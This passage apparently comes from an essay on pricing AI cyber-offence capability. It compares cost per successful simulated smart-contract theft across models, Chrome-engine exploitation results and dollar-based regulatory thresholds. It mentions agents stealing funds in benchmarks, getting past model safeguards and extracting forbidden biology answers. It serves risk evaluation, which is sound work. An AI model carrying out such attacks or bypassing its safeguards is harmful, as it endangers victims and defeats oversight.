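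Most of the cost comes from searching contracts that the agent cannot exploit. On CyberChainBench, where agents knew where the flaw was, GPT-5.5 spent about $5.50 per full theft, counting partial thefts by their share of the profit. An attacker who could guess which contracts were weak would pay something between that and the cost per success of a full search. Attacks are also getting cheaper, as the number of tokens needed for a successful attack fell by about 70 percent across four generations of Claude models. If the cost of GPT-5's whole search fell by the same proportion, each success would cost about $520.

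At these prices, computing costs would hardly stop anyone. Cost per success is therefore more useful than money stolen for judging who could carry out an attack, but it leaves out the work of setting up the agent, getting past the model's safeguards and turning stolen tokens into usable money. Where possible, Huang and colleagues ran their main tests with safety filters off, so their costs do not include getting around those filters.

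### What dollars add to a threshold

Tests without prices are usually better at showing whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. ExploitBench, a test that Cheng and colleagues describe, measures how far a model can get in attacking the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine in 21 of 41 cases, and no other model did so with the same scaffold. On the smart contracts, Mythos Preview's dollar score was only 75 percent higher than the next model's, so the money alone would not have shown how large the change in ability was.

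The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks give direct evidence of whether a model can automate a whole attack. Pricing their data would not make that evidence stronger.

Skill at attacking public code may also not carry over to other targets. BountyBench's systems are open source, and most of the contracts in CyberChainBench have public code, but a lot of important software doesn't have public code. Zhang (2026) reports in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* that GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved only 31.5 percent of 262 test programs without source code. GPT-6 Astra has since done much better than Sol on OpenAI's own test of this skill, so the gap may have narrowed.

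A dollar figure helps when the threshold is also stated in dollars. OpenAI counts hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as severe harm. The thefts in CyberChainBench, from 2020 to 2026, total about $1 billion. An agent that could repeat all of them would still fall far below that threshold, although the same agent might be able to attack a power grid. Whether an agent reached a limit such as "steals $100 million in simulation" would also depend on how much money people had kept in flawed contracts.

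A threshold based on cost would avoid this problem. A regulator could require stronger safeguards once a model can break into a specified, well-defended network for less than $10,000 in computing costs. Testers would still judge the attack's success without using a price, and the dollar limit would indicate how many people could afford to try it. The regulator would have to update the limit as computing became cheaper.

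Biological risk has no comparable market. Companies don't publish bounties for ways to make a dangerous pathogen, and releasing completed examples as a benchmark would be reckless. Testers can run an attack on a copy of a blockchain and count the money taken, but they can't copy a disease outbreak. A developer could pay people to get forbidden biology answers out of its model, but the price would reflect how hard it is to bypass the safeguards rather than how much the answers help someone in a laboratory. Economists could put a dollar value on the deaths an outbreak might cause, but that value would depend on how likely they assumed the attack was to succeed, which is what the test needs to measure.
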